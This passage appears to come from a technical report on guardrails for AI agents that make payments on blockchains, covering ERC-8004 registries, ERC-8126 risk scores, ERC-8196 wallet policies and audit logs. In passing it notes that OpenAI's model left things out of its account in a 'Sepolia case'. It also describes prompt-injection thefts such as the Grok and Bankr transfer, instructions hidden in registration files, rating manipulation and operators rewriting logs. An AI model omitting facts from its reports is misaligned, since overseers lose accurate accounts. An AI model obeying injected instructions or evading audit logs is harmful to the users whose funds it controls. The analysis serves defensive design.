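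None of the three drafts defines a shared budget, a running total or a command that revokes an agent's access on every chain. Developers can put these in the data of an ERC-7786 message, but two wallets could process that data correctly only if both used the same format. The format would need to identify the budget, the period and the chain, and specify whether an amount is a loan, a payment or a return.

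Intents can nevertheless make the shared budget much simpler, because the user can keep all the agent's money on one chain. Every purchase then starts from the account on Ethereum, which enforces the $1,000 limit with a running total. The user has to revoke the agent's access only on that account, although fillers may still complete orders that are already open. The filler waits for the cross-chain message and charges for the wait. The account still has to check the final recipient in the order's data, or a hijacked agent could have the money delivered to an attacker. If the verifier accepts a false claim of delivery, a dishonest filler can take the payment for that order, but the $1,000 limit caps the total of such losses each day.

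## Ethereum's drafts for registering, scoring and binding agents

In the earlier examples, the user named one data provider in advance. An agent that looks for sellers on several chains by itself may find only unfamiliar ones. Three Ethereum specifications address this problem. ERC-8004 gives agents a public identity and a place for customers' feedback. ERC-8126 turns a set of security checks into a risk score. ERC-8196 describes a wallet that carries out an agent's actions only if they fit the owner's policy and the agent's risk score is low enough.

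ERC-8004, ERC-8126 and ERC-8196 all began as drafts, but only the last two are now final. The Cryptonomist (2026) reported in June that ERC-8126 had become final about five months after it was proposed, and took the speed as a sign of broad agreement among developers. Final status means that the text is settled, which is not evidence that wallets use it. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) still called ERC-8004, on which ERC-8126 depends, a proposed standard in October 2026.

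### One seller's path through ERC-8004

ERC-8004 defines three registries, which are smart contracts that anyone can read. Suppose a company runs an agent that sells price data, and a user's agent is looking for some.

1. The company registers its agent in the *Identity Registry*. The registry creates an NFT, say number 22, and assigns it to the company's account. The NFT points to a registration file with the agent's name, a description and the web addresses of its services.
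2. The user's agent reads the file, looks up earlier customers' ratings in the *Reputation Registry*, and buys the data.
3. It then posts its own feedback, which consists of a number, up to two tags such as "uptime", and an optional link to a file with details such as proof of payment. The seller can reply. The customer can withdraw the feedback, but the record of it stays on the ledger.
4. The seller can ask an independent validator to check a piece of its work. The validator records the result in the *Validation Registry*.

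The fourth step is not yet possible on the main networks. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed the first two registries as live on Ethereum, Base and BNB Chain in April, and the Validation Registry as live only on test networks. According to Alchemy, the Validation Registry's developers withdrew it to rework it with specialists in trusted hardware, and teams that need validation now connect to particular providers.

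The first version of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required the seller to authorize each customer before they could give feedback. A later text on Ethereum's site kept this rule and set a scale from 0 to 100 for scores. The revision that the *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation* dates to January 2026 allows almost any positive or negative number. In the deployed contracts, any account except the agent's owner and operators can post a score without the seller's consent.

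The old rule did little to stop sellers from praising themselves, since a dishonest seller could authorize fake customers. It did make bad ratings from competitors harder to post, because the seller first had to accept the competitor as a customer. The new rule removes that obstacle, but it also prevents sellers from choosing their reviewers.

### Identity on several chains

An agent's full identifier consists of the chain's number, the registry's address and the agent's number in that registry. The registry has the same address on every chain that Quicknode lists, so only the chain's number distinguishes agent 22 on Ethereum from agent 22 on Base, which may belong to somebody else. Software that drops the chain's number will confuse the two.

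Each chain has its own registry so that smart contracts there can read it without a cross-chain message. The drawback is that a company active on two chains has two identities and two sets of ratings.

An agent's registration file can list its identities on other chains, but the registries do not check these claims, so a fraudster can list a reputable agent's identity as its own. A careful buyer would accept the link only if the reputable agent's file also lists the agent claiming it.

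Few agents have such links so far. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 629 of 173,473 registered agents, or 0.4%, declared identities on two or more main networks. It also found little correlation between the ratings of agents that had feedback on two chains. The correlation was 0.05 for 159 agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base, and 0.14 for 28 agents on Ethereum and Base, and neither differs reliably from zero. This is weak evidence that agents behave differently on different chains. Nearly all the BNB ratings in the comparison lie between 90 and 100, which leaves little variation to correlate with the Base ratings.

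Xiong and colleagues advise against combining ratings across chains until each chain's ratings are harder to fake. Posting one rating costs a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum but 0.27 cents on Base, so an attacker could raise a combined score for less money by posting fake ratings on Base.

An agent's identity is an NFT, so its owner can sell it. When the NFT changes hands, the registry clears the payment address so that payments don't go to the previous owner, but the ratings stay with the agent's number. A fraudster can therefore buy a good record. Someone hiring an agent could count only the feedback since the last transfer, but a transfer is not suspicious in itself. For example, an account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities at registration and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses.

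An owner can also change the agent without selling it, for instance by replacing its AI model, while the number and its ratings stay the same.

### How many of the registered agents do anything

Registrations have grown quickly. Jin and Chen's *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) analysed 386,665 of them in June, and Zhang and colleagues report more than 550,000 for October. These studies may cover different chains, so their figures are not a reliable measure of growth, and they are even less reliable as a measure of how many agents are in use.

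Xiong and colleagues collected every event from the Identity and Reputation registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from launch until 13 May 2026. They fetched each agent's registration file and checked whether it followed the standard and listed at least one service. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base passed both checks, roughly 12,000 agents or 7% of the total. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had never had a file.

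The share of agents that a customer could hire may be lower, because a listed service may not work. It could also be higher, because the test rejected any file that lacked the standard's exact label. On Base, 25% of agents had such a file, and some of those agents may work. Gong cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, which also found many registrations but little activity.

### Ratings for a fraction of a cent

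The ratings have worse problems than the registrations. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account to the account that first sent it money, and flagged reviewers who shared a funder. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Removing the flagged reviewers' feedback would leave no rating for 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base.

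A shared funder does not prove fraud, because one company may set up accounts for many honest users. The behaviour of some groups is stronger evidence. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the accounts never sent another transaction. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 pieces of feedback, about three-quarters of the chain's total.

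On each chain, at least 98.7% of feedback contained neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Reviewers might have paid without mentioning it, so Xiong and colleagues also searched Base for payments. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had sent USDC to anyone by the method that x402 uses.

A plain average makes the attacker's work easy. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, one more rating of

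*v* = (*n* + 1) × *τ* − *n* × *m*

moves the mean to any target *τ*. For an agent with nine ratings that average 60, an attacker who wants a mean of 90 posts a rating of 10 × 90 − 9 × 60 = 360. The same method can ruin a competitor. Xiong and colleagues calculate that the agent with the most ratings, 1,552 with a mean of 99.9, would fall to zero after a single rating of about −155,000.

A ceiling of 100 would stop these extreme values but not the attack. The attacker would need

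*n* × (*τ* − *m*) / (100 − *τ*) = 9 × 30 / 10 = 27

ratings of 100, which would cost about 7 cents on Base. With a median instead of a mean, the attacker would have to supply about half of all the ratings, though at these prices that is also cheap for most agents.

The standard does not recommend averaging everybody's ratings, and the registry's summary function requires the caller to name the reviewers to count. Ratings from strangers therefore cannot affect a buyer who counts only trusted reviewers. But a buyer who has never heard of a seller is unlikely to know the seller's customers. De Rossi and colleagues expected specialised scoring services to solve this problem, but Xiong and colleagues found that the services needed to rate the reviewers had not yet emerged.

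So far there is little to steal. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could identify, the median agent had received 70 cents in total. The danger grows if agents pay larger sums to better-rated sellers, because a rating does not limit the money at risk, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

Their alternative, AgentValve, replaces the rating with amounts of money. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, say $10, and a payment needs a path of sufficient trust from the buyer to the seller. The payment reserves that trust. Good or neutral feedback from the buyer releases it, while bad feedback uses it up permanently. If honest agents have extended $20 in total to a fraudster's accounts, they can never have more than $20 at risk there at once, however many new accounts the fraudster creates.

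Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype with up to 10,000 fake identities, and the amount at risk stayed within the limit. Approving a common payment costs between 4 and 21 cents, which is too much for a purchase of a few cents. Someone also has to choose the system's initial members, whom everyone assumes to be honest. The system is still closer to a guardrail than anything in ERC-8004, because a smart contract rejects payments above the limit.

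### Checking a piece of work

Feedback records what customers thought of an agent. Validation is an independent check on a particular result, and ERC-8004 allows several methods:

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running the work, with money at stake | The result follows from the program and the recorded input, or nobody disputed it in time | Whether the input was true |
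| Cryptographic proof of a model's output | A given model produced this output from this input | Whether the output is correct or wise |
| Hardware attestation | Which program a machine was running | Whether the program is sound |

AgentChain's developers describe an example of the first method in a discussion thread on *ERC-8004*. The customer locks the payment in a contract. The worker deposits collateral and delivers the result with a fingerprint of the computation. Anyone can then dispute the result within 24 hours, or up to 48 when the network is busy. In a dispute, the two sides compare intermediate results, and each round narrows their disagreement to one-eighth of the remaining steps. A computation of 4 billion steps takes 11 rounds, since 8¹¹ is about 8.6 billion. A proof of the single remaining step decides who was right, and the loser forfeits the deposit.

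The deposit has to be large if people rarely check. Suppose a worker gains $100 from cheating on a job and there is a 10% chance that somebody re-runs it. With a deposit of *D*, cheating loses money on average only if

0.1 × *D* > 0.9 × 100

so the deposit must exceed $900. If nobody disputes a result, a reader learns only that no one found it worthwhile to object.

This method also requires two honest runs to give the same result. Another developer objects in a post on *ERC-8004* that an AI agent's output will never match its earlier output. That is true of an agent that picks its words partly at random or reads live web pages. It is less of a problem for a model with a fixed random seed, recorded inputs and identical arithmetic on both machines. Everyone who re-runs the work also has to see the input, so the method is unsuitable for medical records or a private trading strategy.

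A cryptographic proof avoids the second run by showing that a particular model produced a particular output. A contract can check the proof before releasing money. But this would not have prevented the theft from Grok's wallet. Grok did produce the translation that Bankr's agent took for an order, so a proof of its output would have been valid.

Hardware attestation has a similar limitation, since an approved program can still follow an instruction hidden in its input.

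Validation protects the buyer's money only if payment is held until the result is known. A contributor to the thread *ERC-8004* proposes holding the payment in a contract until an agreed condition is met, such as a vote, a re-run by a trusted third party, a hardware proof or the end of a period without a dispute.

In the earlier text on Ethereum's site, the seller's side requests the validation and names the validator, who responds with a number from 0 to 100. A seller could therefore name a friend who would respond with 100, so buyer and seller should agree on the validator before the work begins.

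### ERC-8126's risk score

*ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) covers an agent's technical setup rather than its work. It defines five checks that competing companies can carry out off-chain, on the agent's contract, its program code, its website, its wallet's history and the picture in its registration file. Each check gives a risk score from 0 (lowest) to 100. The overall score is the simple average of the checks that apply, and a score of 20 or less counts as low risk.

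A simple average can hide one very bad result. If four checks give 5 and the wallet check gives 80, the score is (4 × 5 + 80) / 5 = 20, which is still low risk. In the discussion thread on *ERC-8126*, the proposal's author asked whether to add weights, but the final rules keep the simple average, so the picture check counts as much as the wallet check, even when the wallet has links to stolen funds.

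An agent may also be able to improve its score by omitting information. The contract, code and picture checks apply only if the registration file lists those items. Suppose an agent scores 10 for its website, 10 for its wallet and 70 for its contract, a mean of 30. If its owner removes the contract from the file, the mean falls to 10.

None of the five checks tests the AI model's judgment or its resistance to prompt injection. An agent with a low score may have a secure website and a wallet with a clean history, but it could still obey a hostile message.

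### The policy fields in ERC-8196

ERC-8196 is much closer to a guardrail, because a smart contract checks each action. *ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) lists the fields that a policy must contain. The table applies them to the policy from the comparison of chains, which lets an agent pay one data provider up to 100 USDC a day for seven days. The table leaves out the fields that identify the policy and its owner.

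| Field | Entry for this policy | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| `agentAddress`, `agentId` | The agent's signing address and registered number | Who may act, and whose score applies |
| `allowedActions` | "transfer" | Unclear, because the standard does not define the word |
| `allowedContracts`, `blockedContracts` | The USDC contract is allowed | The contract, but not the recipient |
| `maxValuePerTx` | An amount in wei | A limit on ether only |
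| `maxValuePerDay` (optional) | An amount in wei | A limit on ether only |
| `validAfter`, `validUntil` | The start, and seven days later | The seven days |
| `minVerificationScore` | 20 | A maximum risk score of 20 |

A wei is the smallest unit of ether, equal to 10⁻¹⁸ ether. As in the earlier example of a cap on ether, a USDC payment passes even a limit of zero wei. The policy also has no field for the recipient, which is inside the call's data. A wallet that enforced only these fields would apply the seven-day limit but not the other two conditions.

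In the opening post of the *ERC-8196* thread, the proposal's author asked whether the policy covers the main constraints people need for safe delegation. It does not for an agent that pays in stablecoins, because the policy would need to specify at least a token, a recipient and a limit in that token's own units.

The limits do work for ether if the owner sets both. With a limit of 0.05 ether per transaction and no daily limit, an agent can spend 5 ether in 100 transactions. The function that registers a policy requires a number for the daily limit, but the standard does not specify whether zero means no limit or no spending, so developers could interpret it differently.

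The name `minVerificationScore` is also misleading. Lower scores are better in ERC-8126, and the wallet must reject an agent whose score is above the "minimum". A developer who enters 80, thinking it is strict, will admit agents that ERC-8126 classes as high risk.

Even an entry of 20 may let in an agent that nobody has checked. ERC-8196 requires the wallet to fetch the score through a function called `getLatestRiskScore`, but that function is optional in ERC-8126, and a provider that offers it may decide how it handles an agent without a score. If the function fails, the wallet can block the action. But if it returns zero, the value an empty entry in an Ethereum contract normally contains, the unknown agent appears to have the lowest possible risk. ERC-8126's sample code wrongly returns zero when no check has produced a valid number.

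Cronian and Johnson add that a wallet must reject an agent if the wallet check finds malicious activity, even when the overall score is acceptable. This is sensible because averaging hides bad results. But the lookup returns only the overall score, and ERC-8126 gives the detailed results only to the holder of the agent's wallet, so the user's smart account has no standard way to follow the rule.

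### What the agent signs and what the wallet receives

To act under a policy, the agent signs a message with nine parts: its address, the action name, the target contract, the amount of ether, the call data, a serial number, an expiry time, the policy fingerprint and a commitment to a random number. Someone then calls the wallet's `executeAction` function, and the wallet checks the score, policy and signature before carrying out the action.

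The wallet can check the signature only if it has an exact copy of all nine parts. The function passes only six of them to the wallet. The wallet can take the agent's address from the policy, but the action's name and the signature's expiry time are still missing.

One wallet developer might work around this by trying every allowed action name and using the policy's expiry time for the signature, while another might pack the missing parts into the signature field. An agent written for one of these wallets would then produce signatures that the other rejects, which defeats the purpose of a common interface.

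The first workaround also prevents an agent from signing a payment that expires after five minutes, because every signature has to last as long as the policy. Anyone who obtains a signed but unsent payment can submit it days later if the policy is still active.

Supplying the action's name would not be enough, because the standard has no rule for checking that it matches the function the call uses. A hijacked agent could sign "swap" and attach data for a transfer. The wallet has to work out the action from the data, as the smart accounts described earlier do when they read its first four bytes.

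The random number protects against a dishonest host, which could otherwise run the agent's model many times and submit only the output it likes. The agent commits to the number in advance and reveals it later, so the host cannot pick a number that gives the output it wants. But the interface has no function for revealing the number, so each wallet would need its own method.

Outsiders can check only part of a policy through the standard interface. Its read function returns the agent, the owner, the limit per transaction, the expiry time and whether the policy is active. A business partner who wants to know the daily limit or the allowed contracts has to find and decode the transaction that registered the policy.

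### One policy on two chains

The policy has no field for a chain, so daily limits on two chains add up, as they do for other smart accounts.

Copying the policy can also attach the wrong score, because the `agentId` field contains only the agent's number, not the chain or the registry. If the agent is number 22 on Ethereum and the owner copies the policy to Base, the wallet may look up the score of whichever agent is number 22 on Base.

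ERC-8196 uses the EIP-712 signing format, which lets a developer include the chain in a separate header, but ERC-8196 does not specify what this header must contain. If a developer leaves the chain out and the owner has the same wallet address and policy fingerprint on Ethereum and Base, a payment signed for Ethereum might also go through on Base.

### What changed between the published versions

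An earlier version of ERC-8196 on Ethereum's site described three layers: ERC-8004 for registration, ERC-8126 for verification and ERC-8196 for execution. It required the wallet to confirm that the agent was registered before anyone could use a policy. The final version has only two layers and drops that check.

The final version adds the `agentId` field, which in ERC-8126 is the number that ERC-8004's Identity Registry assigns. A wallet that follows the final version therefore still depends on ERC-8004, which can change. ERC-8126's author says in the proposal's thread that it was designed to proceed without waiting for ERC-8004. A provider can publish scores elsewhere while the Validation Registry is unfinished, but it still needs the Identity Registry to find the agent.

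The new field adds the number that the score lookup needs, which the earlier policy did not contain. But the final version does not require the address and the number to belong to the same agent. A dishonest developer could pair their own agent's address with a reputable agent's number and give both to a user. The wallet would then check the reputable agent's score but carry out orders from the developer's agent.

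The revision did not fix the other problems: the missing chain, the limits in wei, the undefined action names, the optional daily limit, the misleading "minimum" and the parts missing from the call. Because the text is now final, fixing them will probably require a new ERC or an extension that wallets adopt separately.

### The case for separate layers

These standards keep identity separate from permission for good reasons. De Rossi and colleagues wanted one registry to serve purchases as different as a pizza and a medical diagnosis, with stronger checks where more is at stake. A registry that enforced the rules needed for a diagnosis would be useless for ordering a pizza.

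Developers who have built on ERC-8004 report a similar experience. The developers of the agent payment tool OmniClaw wrote in the first *ERC-8004* thread that "Identity ≠ authorization". Their tool looks up the seller in ERC-8004, while a separate program that the agent cannot bypass enforces the owner's spending limits and recipient list. Another contributor to that thread has drafted an ERC for smart-contract limits that would work alongside ERC-8004. The draft provides for spending caps, lists of permitted targets, waiting periods and an emergency pause.

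Separate layers should also let a user replace a weak component without changing the rest. ERC-8196 loses this advantage because it requires an ERC-8126 score before an agent can act, even if the user prefers AgentValve or a different scoring system.

Registration and scores reveal little about an agent's next action. Registry entries would have correctly identified Bankr's agent and Lobstar Wilde, but their transfers would still have gone through. A prompt injection can change an agent's behaviour within seconds, but the agent's score stays the same until somebody runs the checks again. Even a new check might find nothing, since the website and contract code would be unchanged.

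Registration can expose agents to attack, because an agent looking for sellers has to read descriptions that strangers wrote. A developer in the first *ERC-8004* thread warns that instructions hidden in on-chain text can mislead every agent that reads it. The buyer's agent should treat a registration file as untrusted data, and its spending limits should hold even if the agent fails to do so.

Scores are more useful than spending limits for choosing whom to deal with. A trustworthy rating would help an agent decide which of five unknown sellers to pay, but a limit of 100 USDC a day would not. If the rating is wrong, the limit caps the loss. An owner could therefore require a good score before adding a seller to the list of recipients, and rely on the limits to control individual payments.

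ERC-8196 instead requires a check of the agent's own score before every action. If the scoring service is offline or wrongly raises the score, the agent cannot pay for data or repay a loan before the lender sells the collateral. Cronian and Johnson warn wallet designers against "unaccountable intermediation", but this rule gives a scoring company a veto over every action. It would be safer to check the score when the owner grants or widens the permission, and to let the owner decide whether a later change in the score should stop the agent.

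## Audit records that link an instruction to a transaction

Scores and spending limits apply before a payment goes through. Afterwards, the user may have to show what they asked for and what the agent was permitted to do, but the ledger records only part of that.

Suppose a user tells an agent to sell 0.05 ether on Ethereum for at least 99 USDC, then pay a data provider 90 USDC on Arbitrum. The user has a different account on each chain, and the one on Arbitrum already holds enough USDC, so no funds cross a bridge. The agent makes the swap, then misreads the invoice and tries to pay 120 USDC. The signer rejects the payment because the user's policy allows no more than 100 USDC per payment. The agent pays the correct 90 USDC on its second attempt.

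A block explorer is a website that presents a blockchain's records in readable form. An Ethereum explorer shows the swap and an Arbitrum explorer shows the payment, each with the accounts, tokens, amounts and time. Neither shows that the two transactions belong to one task, and neither includes the user's instruction or the signer's policy. The attempt to pay 120 USDC is also missing because the signer never signed it.

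### Three layers of records

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an Internet-Draft first published in May 2026, describes how to supply the missing information. The September revision, cited here, addresses internet services in general, and its sample records concern a calendar. The design has three layers.

In the first layer, the user's software records instructions and approvals, the agent records its decisions, and each service records the requests it receives. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that they cannot cancel. The user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent all took part, so the user has to compare their records to find out which one made the mistake. A service should record each request as it arrived, not as the agent describes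 it, because an agent can leave things out, as OpenAI's model did in the Sepolia case.

The draft proposes four types of record:

- *Interaction records* cover conversations, including a user's instructions and approvals.
- *Action records* cover what an agent did, at the point where it took effect.
- *Delegation records* cover authority that one party passes to another, with its scope and conditions.
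- *Authorization transition records* cover every change to a permission, from the first grant to revocation or expiry. Read in order, they give the permission in force at any moment.

The second layer is the audit context, a few identifiers sent with each request in a web header or an access token. A trace identifier stays the same for the whole task, and a parent identifier identifies the event that led to the current one. The context also includes the identities of the acting party and the party it acts for.

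This layer's weak point is that it relies on agents to pass the context along unchanged, although auditors are not supposed to trust the agent. A hijacked agent could leave out the trace identifier or attach one from an innocent task. A signed access token is safer than a header because the agent cannot alter it, though the agent might still use a token from the wrong task.

The third layer is optional and has two parts. An attestation can show which program produced a record. A transparency log, a register that only allows additions, issues a receipt proving that the record existed when the log accepted it.

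Kühlewind and Birkholz are not consistent about who should keep the records. They say that accountability requires an independent auditing service, but they also allow an agent's host to record its activity and each agent to run its own record store. They acknowledge that these arrangements require more trust. A company's claim to follow the architecture would therefore mean little unless the company disclosed who keeps the records.

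The records are for use after the event, and the September version places real-time enforcement outside its scope, so the architecture is not a guardrail. It also cannot deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with collusion among all the parties. A blockchain helps with the refusal to record, because the ledger includes every transaction that takes effect, whether or not the agent's operator cooperates.

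The draft has no formal standing. In May, *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed a working group to write standards for carrying audit information in existing internet protocols. On 6 July, the Internet Engineering Task Force declined the request for a session on the subject, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. The draft was revised in September, but it is still the two authors' own document, its field names are placeholders, and it expires in March 2027.

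### Seven records for one task

For the swap and the payment, the records could look like this. All seven carry the trace identifier `task-7`.

| Record | Parent | Made by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| `int-1` | None | The user's wallet software | The user's signed instruction |
| `auth-1` | `int-1` | The user's wallet software | Permission for the swap and for payments to the provider of up to 100 USDC each, for one hour |
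| `pol-1` | `auth-1` | The signer | Swap of 0.05 ether for at least 99 USDC: allowed |
| `act-1` | `pol-1` | A recorder that watches Ethereum | Chain `eip155:1`, the transaction's identifier, 99.50 USDC received |
| `pol-2` | `auth-1` | The signer | Payment of 120 USDC to the provider: refused, above the limit |
| `pol-3` | `auth-1` | The signer | Payment of 90 USDC to the provider: allowed |
| `act-2` | `pol-3` | A recorder that watches Arbitrum | Chain `eip155:42161`, the transaction's identifier, 90 USDC paid |

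An auditor first collects every record marked `task-7`, which brings together the transactions on both chains. The auditor then follows the parent identifiers from the payment on Arbitrum (`act-2`) back to the signer's check (`pol-3`), the permission (`auth-1`) and the instruction (`int-1`). Ethereum and Arbitrum do not need to exchange messages, because only the records link the transactions.

Although `act-2` identifies a transaction, the transaction contains no reference to `act-2`. After a theft, a dishonest operator could therefore write a new record that assigns the stolen payment to an approved task. To prevent this, the signer can register its decision with a transparency log before sending the transaction, or put a fingerprint of the decision in the transaction.

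The auditor should also list all transactions from the user's two accounts and look for an action record for each. A transaction without one means the log is incomplete. As in the Sepolia case, this check covers only accounts the auditor knows about.

### Recording a refusal

The three records that begin with `pol` don't fit neatly into the draft's four types. An action record covers something that took effect, and the payment of 120 USDC did not. Interaction records include refusals, but that type suits a person who declines a request better than a signer that applies a rule.

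In a January 2026 preprint, Alqithami proposes a Policy Decision Record to make policy enforcement auditable and verifiable in different environments. It would accompany the Transaction Intent Schema, the portable format for stating a transaction's goal. Both are part of the preprint's research roadmap, and neither is a standard.

In the example, the intent would have to state the chain, tokens, amounts, recipient and deadline for each of the two steps, and that the payment comes after the swap. The decision record for the refused payment would need at least the following:

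| Content | Value | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A fingerprint of the unsigned payment of 120 USDC | To prevent someone from attaching the decision to another payment |
| Policy | A fingerprint of the rules in force | To detect a later change to the rules |
| State | What the agent had already spent, and the latest Arbitrum block | To run the check again on the same information |
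| Result | Refused, above the limit of 100 USDC per payment | To distinguish this from an expired permission or a technical fault |
| Signature and time | The signer's | To identify who made the decision and when |

These entries supply the agent, transaction and state that the permission function *P* takes as inputs. An auditor with a copy of the policy can therefore repeat the check instead of trusting the signer's result.

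*A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* (2026), a comparison by a developer working on a related proposal, points out that an onchain check usually returns only yes or no. When the answer is no, a wallet cannot tell its user whether the agent's permission has expired or its budget has run out. The next revision of ERC-8226, a draft for giving an agent a limited mandate, is due to add reason codes. One proposal is to report only the first check that fails, in which case two wallets will give the same reason only if they run the checks in the same order.

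The time of the check also matters. In the discussion below the map, one contributor describes a gap in ERC-4337, where the EntryPoint validates every request in a bundle before carrying out any of them. Suppose an agent's payment passes validation, and an earlier request in the same bundle then freezes the agent's permission. The payment still goes through unless the account checks the permission again. A record that lists the payment only as "allowed" would be accurate about the validation but misleading, because the permission was frozen before the payment went through.

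*The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) defines a different format, with five types of audit and a package of evidence for regulators. It is also an individual draft, although Sato intends it for the standards track, and it expires in November 2026. If the signer used Sato's format and the wallet used Kühlewind and Birkholz's, an auditor would have to translate between them before using the shared identifier.

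### Receipts on the ledger under ERC-8165

Some of this information could go on the ledger. *ERC-8165*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, proposes a common format for an agent's onchain operations. The agent signs an intent, and solvers (the counterpart of ERC-7683's fillers) compete to carry it out. The process has six phases: author, sign, distribute, solve, execute, and verify and record.

Antoine (2026), in *The Missing Verb*, lists the intent's 13 fields. For the swap in the example, they would contain:

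| Fields | Entry |
|---|---|
| `maker`, `agentIdentity` | The account that issues the intent, and the agent's entry in ERC-8004 |
| `inputToken`, `inputAmountMax` | Wrapped ether, at most 0.05 |
| `outputToken`, `outputAmountMin` | USDC, at least 99 |
| `receiver` | The user's account |
| `validAfter`, `validUntil` | Now, and 15 minutes later |
| `feeBps` | 50, a solver's fee of 0.5% |
| `nonce`, `salt` | Numbers that prevent anyone from using the intent twice |
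| `constraintsHash` | A fingerprint of any further conditions |

If the solver obtains 100 USDC, its fee is 100 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.50 USDC, and the user receives 99.50. The contract compares this net amount with the minimum of 99, so the fee cannot reduce the payout below that minimum. The contract then publishes an `IntentFulfilled` event with the solver, the tokens, the amounts, the fee, the receiver and the agent.

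That is much more useful than an ordinary swap record, but Antoine, whose employer sells a block explorer that decodes such events, goes too far in calling it a full audit trail. The agent writes the intent itself, so a hijacked agent could set the minimum to 1 USDC, and the event would still show a successful swap. A reader would have to find the original intent to notice, because the event doesn't include the minimum. If the agent sends its intent privately to solvers, nothing appears on the ledger until one of them fulfils it, and a failed attempt may leave no record.

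The `agentIdentity` field also looks too short. Antoine describes it as the agent's ERC-8004 registry address, which doesn't identify an agent without its number.

ERC-8165 excludes cross-chain messages and authorization policies, so the payment on Arbitrum and the user's permission need separate records. A developer could connect the swap to those records by putting a fingerprint of `pol-1` in the `salt` field. The signed intent would then point back to the signer's decision. Other software would recognise the link only if developers agreed to use `salt` this way.

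Wang, Li and colleagues submitted the proposal on 18 February 2026. According to the map, it was still waiting for acceptance into Ethereum's repository in August, a stage earlier than a published draft. In May, Antoine found no deployment on the main network.

### A log that is hard to rewrite

Whoever stores the seven records could later change one. The operator of the agent might, for instance, want to delete the attempt to overpay. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Identity Framework*, recommends chaining the records together with hashes and anchoring the chain somewhere the operator does not control. If *e*ᵢ is the log's *i*th entry, its hash is

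*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and *H* is the function that computes the fingerprint. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, *h*₀. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same fingerprint, so changing the fifth entry changes *h*₅. Since *h*₅ goes into the calculation of *h*₆, and *h*₆ into that of *h*₇, those change too.

All programs must also format entries in exactly the same way. If one puts the amount before the recipient and another puts it after, they get different hashes for the same payment, and an accurate log will seem to contain a forged entry.

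The hash chain alone offers little protection against the operator who keeps it, who can delete the attempt to overpay and recalculate the later hashes in a fraction of a second. To prevent this, someone else must already hold a copy of *h*₇. The operator can provide one by posting *h*₇ to a blockchain, where it takes only 32 bytes if *H* is the commonly used SHA-256. Cronian and Johnson require a hash-chained log in ERC-8196 and let wallets keep the entries off-chain, with periodic summaries on the blockchain.

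| What the operator does | With the log alone | With *h*₇ already on a blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Changes entry 5 but not the later hashes | Detectable | Detectable |
| Changes entry 5 and recalculates the later hashes | Not detectable | Detectable |
| Deletes the last two entries | Not detectable | Detectable |
| Changes an entry before posting *h*₇ | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Never logs an action | Not detectable | Not detectable |
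| Writes a false first entry | Not detectable | Not detectable |

An operator that posts a hash of its records once a day can rewrite up to a day of them. Posting after every entry prevents most of this rewriting but costs a transaction fee each time.

An operator can also keep two logs and show a different one to each auditor. Publishing the hashes in a single public location prevents this, provided the auditors know the location in advance. Otherwise, the operator can post each log's hashes in a different place and tell each auditor about only one.

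The posted hash shows that the log existed by the time of the block, but not when each event happened. An operator could write all seven entries just before posting the hash and give them earlier times. If an entry includes the hash of a recent block, it must have been written after that block and before the one that contains the log's hash.

### Omissions and false first entries

An unlogged action leaves no gap in the hash chain. If the signer refuses the payment of 120 USDC and writes nothing, `pol-3` follows `act-1` and every hash is correct. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the signer gives the next number to the next event it records. A second participant that keeps its own record can expose the omission. In the example, software outside the agent could log every request it passes to the signer, and the auditor could compare that log with the signer's.

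A false first entry is just as hard to detect. If the operator records the user's instruction as "pay the provider up to 900 USDC" instead of 90, the later hashes show only that nobody has altered the false entry since. The user needs to sign the instruction with a key that neither the agent nor its operator holds. Even then, the log has to identify the right person. In the Grok transfer, Bankr would have logged Grok's post as the owner's order, and a chained log would have preserved the mistake. A parent identifier pointing to the stranger's Morse code message would have been more useful.

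Sharif bases his framework on a distinction between attestation, a claim by some party, and evidence, which anyone can verify without trusting its source. An agent's report that a database query succeeded is an attestation, while a signed hash of the exact request and response, chained to earlier records, is evidence. The distinction is useful, but the agent's hash doesn't prove that the response came from the database, because the agent could invent a response and then hash it. The database's own signature on the response would show where it came from.

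Few services are ready to supply such signatures, according to Sharif's figures. In April 2026, he surveyed more than 1,900 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools. He found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or protection against repeated messages. Sharif works for the company CyberSecAI and did the count himself, so independent confirmation would be valuable. His framework, an informational individual draft from August, sorts the problem into identity, authorization, attestation, evidence and trust, but does not define a protocol.

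### Public records and private users

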